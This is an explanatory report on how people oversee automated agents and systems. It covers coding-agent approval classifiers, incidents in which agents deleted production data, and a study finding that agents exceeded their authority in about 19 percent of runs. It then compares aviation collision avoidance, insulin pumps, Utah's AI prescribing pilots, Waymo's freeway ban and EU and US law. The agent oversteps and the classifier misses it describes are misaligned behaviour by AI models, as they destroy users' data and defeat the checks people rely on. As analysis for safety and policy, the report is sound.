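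The classifier has the same 83 percent catch rate as the intensive-care doctors in the simulated ward, but a lower false rejection rate than the doctors, who wrongly stopped 29 percent of safe recommendations. The tasks are too different to show which is the better judge, but the dosing agent can illustrate how a lower false rejection rate affects the return. Before any deduction for review, the agent's average return would be about 625 units per episode with the doctors' rates and about 911 with the classifier's. The share of episodes with a severe error would be the same, because both reviewers miss equally many errors.

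In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched approval off, but arguably worse for people who check every action carefully. It says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

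Other companies have built similar systems. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can pass approvals to a separate reviewer agent, as Osmani describes in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. Cursor's version, Auto-review, uses a small model that can open project files before allowing or blocking an action. Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and that about 7 percent of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had roughly 40 percent of actions blocked.

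Cursor's 4 percent includes justified blocks, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4 percent. Cursor tested its classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from its own developers' sessions and on artificial dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate. Their figures show that Auto-review seldom interrupts people but don't measure how much harm it prevents.

### Staged changes and backups out of reach

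A system can collect the agent's changes and apply them only after a person has seen them together, instead of judging each action separately. Railway's dashboard does this with changes to a project. The user sees what will be different, can discard individual changes, and then applies the rest.

Staging changes this way would have suited Yue's task, because the agent could have produced a complete list before acting on any message. But an agent can't leave every step until the end if it has to see the real effect of one step before choosing the next. A person may also skim a list of 500 changes as carelessly as they would click through 500 requests.

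Delayed deletion allows the action but postpones its permanent effect. Railway's 48-hour delay would have been ample for Crane, who knew within minutes that something was wrong, but it may be too short for an archive that nobody opens for months.

Backups are the last resort and should be stored where the agent's credentials can't reach them. In the example above, the classifier missed 1.7 dangerous actions in 10,000. If a team can recover from nine in ten of those, the expected number of lasting losses falls to 0.17. But this assumes the safeguards fail independently. At PocketOS, the database and its regular backups failed together because they were in one volume that a single token could delete.

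Recovery also depends on the kind of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer who had lost data asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. Someone replied that the cases were very different because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume, for which Railway kept a snapshot, while this customer's data had been erased inside a database that still existed.

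The only way to be sure that a backup works is to restore it before an emergency. Asking the agent is not enough, as Replit's customer found. A backup also can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again, so actions that send information out need a check beforehand.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

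Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That interpretation is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. The study doesn't show how often an interruption came in time to prevent harm.

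Agents also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Only 11 percent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

The study also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. About 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, for instance sending an email to a customer.

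Claude made these estimates and often labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73 percent is probably too high. Humans were involved in 67 percent of actions on complex tasks and 87 percent on simple ones. Even 0.8 percent of a million actions is about 8,000, though most of those were probably harmless.

### How often agents exceed their authority

An agent can do something its user never authorised without causing any harm, and most safety tests would not count this as a failure. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts these unauthorised actions directly. The researchers, at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had overstepped and expanded them into 286 test tasks.

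Each task had a written user instruction, criteria for finishing, and a list of actions that would go too far. In one task, the agent could consult a programming forum about an error but had no authority to post there in the user's name. The test environment did not block forbidden actions, and the agent could always finish the task without them. A simulated user answered any questions the agent asked.

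Zhang and colleagues ran four models in three kinds of agent software, each with low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5 percent for the best of the 24 combinations to 26.6 percent for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high). Agents that finished more tasks were no better at staying within their authority.

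The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers built the tasks around situations where agents had already overstepped. But they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, and the tasks were short. Many of the oversteps were minor. Tasks where overstepping caused no direct harm to safety or privacy made up 36.6 percent of the total.

The possibility of harm didn't clearly make the agents more careful. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether overstepping would do direct harm, the agents overstepped 17.9 percent of the time when it would and 20.8 percent when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

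Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for those that did not. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and type of task. But they did not randomly assign agents to ask or not, so some tasks may have made it easier both to ask and to stay within bounds. Even if asking helps, it is not enough on its own to keep agents within bounds.

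### Should every action need approval?

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action. In its view, such a rule would slow work down without necessarily making it safer, because people tire of approving and experienced users already supervise in other ways. Anthropic thinks oversight depends on whether a person can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells these agents, so it benefits from fewer interruptions, but Wang and colleagues, who have no product to sell, also found failures that an approval step would have missed.

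The two incidents are the best argument for requiring approval instead of relying on monitoring. Crane was watching his computer when the agent deleted the database, but the deletion took only nine seconds, which was too fast for him to intervene. Yue noticed the problem almost at once but could not stop the agent from her phone. Monitoring prevents harm only if the damage happens slowly enough and the person can stop the agent. Approval doesn't depend on either condition because it comes before the action.

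Anthropic's evidence about experienced users also comes mainly from programming, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that users may move away from approval more slowly where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Checking a dosing agent's work takes that much expertise.

Approval also makes it clearer who made a decision. In Ahmed's article, Crawford warns of "accountability laundering", in which companies blame the algorithm when something goes wrong. But lawmakers who require human oversight also have to avoid rules that make one person click through thousands of requests, since these could shift the blame to someone who had no real chance to notice the error.

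Anthropic and Crane disagree less than they first appear to, because Anthropic objects to requiring approval for every action and Crane asks for it only when an action is destructive. At five seconds each, 10,000 approvals take about 14 hours. If 0.8 percent of those actions, or 80, are irreversible, a person could spend a full minute on each and finish in 80 minutes.

This depends on identifying irreversible actions correctly, which may be better done outside the agent. The PocketOS agent apparently mistook a production volume for a staging one. Deleting the volume from the dashboard could be undone, but deleting it through the API was, as far as Crane could tell, permanent. Railway's software could more easily have distinguished these cases and held the command until a person confirmed it.

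## Where machines act and where they advise: aircraft, medicine and cars

Systems used in aviation, medicine and driving divide the work between person and machine in different ways. The severity of an error explains only part of the difference. It also matters how much time there is and whether a person is able to respond. A software team can make its agent get a person's approval before deleting a database, because a minute's delay does no harm. But two aircraft on a collision course may have less than a minute left, and a fighter pilot who has fainted can't approve anything.

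### Collision warnings for pilots

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots about nearby aircraft. If a collision seems imminent, it also recommends a manoeuvre, such as a climb or a descent. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the main steps:

1. TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and estimates how soon and how closely they will pass.
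2. If both figures are below set limits, it calculates where a standard climb and a standard descent would lead, allowing the pilot five seconds to respond.
3. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance, and then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough.

If both aircraft have the system, the one that chooses first sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb", so that they don't both move the same way.

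Simulations suggest that the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) reduces the risk of a collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews follow its advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advice. Procedures now give TCAS advice priority over the controller's instructions.

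TCAS therefore only advises, but pilots are not supposed to judge each recommendation on its merits the way the doctors in the simulated ward did. A pilot has a few seconds and often has less information about the other aircraft than the system does, so second-guessing it would probably do more harm than good.

TCAS produces many needless alerts in busy airspace, which makes it harder to keep pilots obeying its alerts promptly. Its rules are also difficult to improve, because changing one can affect collisions and alerts in ways that are hard to predict. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore began supporting a successor, ACAS X, in the early 2010s.

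### How ACAS X calculates its advice

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain that noisy sensors and unpredictable pilots make such systems hard to design. ACAS X deals with this by treating an encounter as a Markov decision process. In the version for airliners, its parts are:

- **State:** the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advice.
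- **Actions:** the possible recommendations, including none.
- **Transitions:** the other aircraft accelerates at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay.
- **Costs:** a large one for a collision, and smaller ones for giving advice, strengthening it or reversing it.

The state has to include the previous advice because otherwise the system could not tell whether a new recommendation would be a reversal.

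A computer finds the best policy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment the aircraft would meet. It values the final states first, then uses those values to score each action one step earlier, and so on. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) explains that the developers load the finished table of scores onto the aircraft. In flight, the system only has to look up the best action.

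Suppose two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and the system has two more chances to alert. A collision costs 10,000 units and an alert costs 100 (these numbers are invented). Four times out of five, the aircraft drift safely apart before the second chance. Otherwise they stay on course, with a 10 percent risk of collision without an alert and 0.5 percent with one. The expected costs at the second chance are then

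alert: 100 + 0.005 × 10,000 = 150

no alert: 0.10 × 10,000 = 1,000

The system would alert if the aircraft were still on course. Now suppose an alert at the first chance would reduce the collision risk to 0.1 percent:

alert now: 100 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 110

wait: 0.2 × 150 = 30

Both choices leave a 0.1 percent collision risk, but waiting avoids four out of five alerts. If the later alert left a risk above 4.5 percent, alerting immediately would be better.

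The real policy has the same feature. When two aircraft are flying level at almost the same altitude, it can be best to wait until it is clear which will end up higher. Because sensors can't determine the exact state, ACAS X averages the table's values over several possible states, weighted by their probability.

ACAS X has the same kind of objective as a reinforcement learning agent, but its developers calculated its policy from a specified model of how aircraft and pilots behave instead of having it learn by trial. The policy can't lose its response to a danger during a flight, and its values don't depend on a small sample of past outcomes. It can still be wrong if the model is wrong or the costs are badly chosen. The developers spent 15 months alternating between simulations and adjustments to get the balance right.

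Researchers have also tried learned policies, as in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022). Katz and colleagues, some of whom helped develop ACAS X, warn that such techniques are often brittle and need careful tuning to be safe.

### Testing for collisions that almost never happen

Passenger jets have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, and fly about 75 million hours a year. By the rule of three, showing that a new system keeps the rate below this would take nearly 2 billion hours without a collision, or about 26 years of the world's jet traffic.

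The developers therefore relied on simulation, using models of aircraft encounters based on nine months of radar tracks from across the United States. They counted near misses, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Importance sampling is useful here too.

Reinforcement learning is also used in testing. In adaptive stress testing, an agent searches the simulator for the most likely ways the collision-avoidance system could fail. A mistake by this agent harms nobody. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), which applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, also reports that ACAS X significantly improved on TCAS in safety and alert rates. RTCA, a US standards organisation, accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

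In test flights, pilots flew 279 scripted encounters with the airliner version, which helped the developers check the simulator and find problems with the alerts. A hospital would struggle to copy this approach, because a patient's response to a drug is much harder to model than the motion of an aircraft.

### Taking control at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in some fighter jets can fly the aircraft itself. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, it compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map and starts an automatic recovery at the last instant before a crash. It has to act because hard turns can make pilots faint or lose their sense of direction, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning.

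A needless recovery could disrupt a mission or make pilots distrust the system. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, therefore requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a crash. Waiting until the last moment gives an alert pilot as much time as possible to pull up first. The delay is acceptable because the ground doesn't move, so the system can predict a crash far more reliably than TCAS can predict another pilot's behaviour. The pilot can also override the system.

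Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying into the ground accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system, Auto GCAS, has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 and can prevent 98 percent of such F-16 deaths. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. The counts may differ because the pages date from different times.

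The saves are fairly strong evidence because each aircraft was moments from the ground, though someone still had to judge that the pilot would not have recovered. The 98 percent figure describes the system's capability, not a measured fall in deaths. Neither figure shows how often the system pulled up needlessly.

### Insulin pumps that act within limits

Automated insulin delivery connects a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and control software. The sensor typically takes a reading every five minutes, and the software then raises, lowers or stops the background flow of insulin. In most systems the wearer still has to enter meals and confirm the larger doses for them.

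A reading every five minutes means 288 possible adjustments a day, many while the wearer is asleep, so approving each one is impractical. Approval is also unnecessary as long as each adjustment is small, because the software can correct most of its mistakes as new readings arrive.

The severe error is too much insulin, which can lower blood sugar enough to cause unconsciousness or death. Nobody can remove the insulin once it is delivered, although sugar or an emergency injection of the hormone glucagon can counteract it. The software may therefore cut the flow to zero by itself, but it may add insulin only up to a cap. Stopping insulin for many hours is also dangerous, so the systems sound alarms and, if the sensor fails, generally return to a preset flow.

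Commercial insulin-delivery systems mostly use control formulas that engineers designed. Many also adapt their settings to how much insulin the wearer has recently needed, which is a limited form of learning, but they don't discover a policy by maximising reward. The learned insulin policies in Joshi and colleagues' deferral experiments treated only simulated patients.

A cap on each change would help if the dosing agent's severe errors came from single large doses. It would do little against a series of slightly high doses unless the hospital also capped the total dose over several hours.

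### Widening autonomy in Utah

Utah is testing whether an AI can move from advising to acting. In October 2026, Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the state had approved an AI from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

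1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives largely the same account. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The state's version is probably more reliable, since the state sets the terms.

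To advance, the AI needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. But 500 patients without a serious event would only show that the rate is below about 0.6 percent. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61 percent chance of treating 500 patients without a serious event.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm an error causes. If a correct prescription brings 1 unit of benefit, prescribing with a 0.6 percent error rate does more good than harm as long as an error causes less than about 165 units of harm. It is plausible that errors with acne creams stay below that limit, since most patients who react badly can stop using them. The AI can't prescribe pills, and it has to turn away or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected. The same evidence would be far too weak for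 the dosing agent, whose severe errors each cause 5,000 units of harm.

Agreement with physicians is also an incomplete measure. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations, but the remaining cases could be harmless differences of opinion or include every dangerous mistake.

The third stage would catch few rare errors by sampling alone. If one patient in 1,000 received a harmful prescription, 10,000 patients would include about ten such cases, and a 10 percent sample would have a 35 percent chance of missing all of them. The state therefore depends heavily on patients to report problems. Once a severe adverse event is discovered, the company must report it within 24 hours, and every prescription goes back to human review.

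An earlier Utah pilot uses an AI from Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The AI could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 in each group of medicines before that group can advance, so a good record on common drugs no longer counts as evidence about rarer ones.

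### Withdrawing autonomy from Waymo

Waymo's driverless cars have a much longer record. In September 2026 the company said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 percent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes over some 271 million miles, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

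With numbers that large, chance is an unlikely explanation. The main uncertainty is Waymo's estimate of how human drivers would have done on the same roads. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, cautions that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. But an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

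Neither result provides much evidence about the rarest and worst crashes. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison.

The averages can also hide a weakness in one kind of situation. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway driving in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and resumed in July. After that, three cars entered an active construction closure. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes this and another incident, in which a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to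 public safety". Waymo says the incidents at the construction site caused no injuries or collisions.

The ban is based on incidents rather than a crash rate, so it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. If they are safer there, the ban could lead to more injuries. But the incidents do show that an earlier fix had failed and that the remaining error could kill road workers. Unlike one driver's confusion about traffic cones, the error may also affect the whole fleet, since cars running the same software may all make the same mistake at the same closure.

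The 82 percent figure can't settle the matter either. Waymo had opened freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so most of the miles behind the average probably came from other roads.

California restricted Waymo's autonomy only on freeways, where the problem was. The ban covers driverless operation and testing there, but Waymo says it will continue testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The company also stopped freeway rides in other states. The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

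### Comparing the systems

| System | Possible harm from an error | Time for a person to react | Can someone undo it? | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS and ACAS X (advise) | Needless manoeuvre or a collision | Seconds | The manoeuvre, but not a collision | Pilot |
| Auto GCAS (acts briefly) | Needless recovery or a crash | Almost none | The recovery, but not a crash | Pilot, if conscious |
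| Insulin delivery (acts within limits) | Dangerously low blood sugar | Minutes to hours | Partly, with sugar or glucagon | Wearer |
| Utah acne pilot (moving from advising to acting) | Irritated skin or a missed condition | Usually days | Mostly, by stopping the cream | Physician or patient |
| Waymo (acts) | Injury or death | Often under a second | No | Usually nobody in time |

Waymo's cars have the most autonomy of these systems, despite how severe their errors can be, because a passenger or a distant employee could rarely step in fast enough to prevent a crash. The alternative is a human driver, who also makes fatal errors. When nobody can review a machine's decisions in time, the choice depends on whether the machine or the human makes fewer severe errors in the same conditions. The case for autonomy therefore rests almost entirely on measured safety records.

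The systems also differ in how they choose actions. TCAS follows hand-written rules, ACAS X uses a calculated table, and Auto GCAS and most insulin pumps use algorithms that engineers designed. Waymo's software relies heavily on machine learning, but it is not publicly clear how much of its driving policy comes from reinforcement learning. Nolla's AI interprets photographs of the face, but can choose only from treatments that people approved in advance. The safety records of these systems are therefore weak evidence about policies that maximise reward, such as the AI Clinician for sepsis.

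### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, reject its output, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

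Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and specific laws, with stricter conditions for health data. If the decision relies on consent or a contract, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

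Article 22 can still apply when a system's output is called "advice". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a hospital could have trouble arguing that a clinician made the decision if the clinician approved every dose without reviewing it.

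In the United States, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The exemption applies only if the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. It doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also treats urgency as a problem, because a professional with no time to check the reasoning has to rely on the result.

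State pilot programs don't remove these federal duties. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's AI is a device that needs FDA review. The Utah office says its pilot programs don't interfere with the FDA's authority.

A dosing agent that set the pump itself would clearly be a medical device. One that only advised might still be a device, because a clinician can't independently check a dose when the only reason given is that a neural network estimated a higher return.
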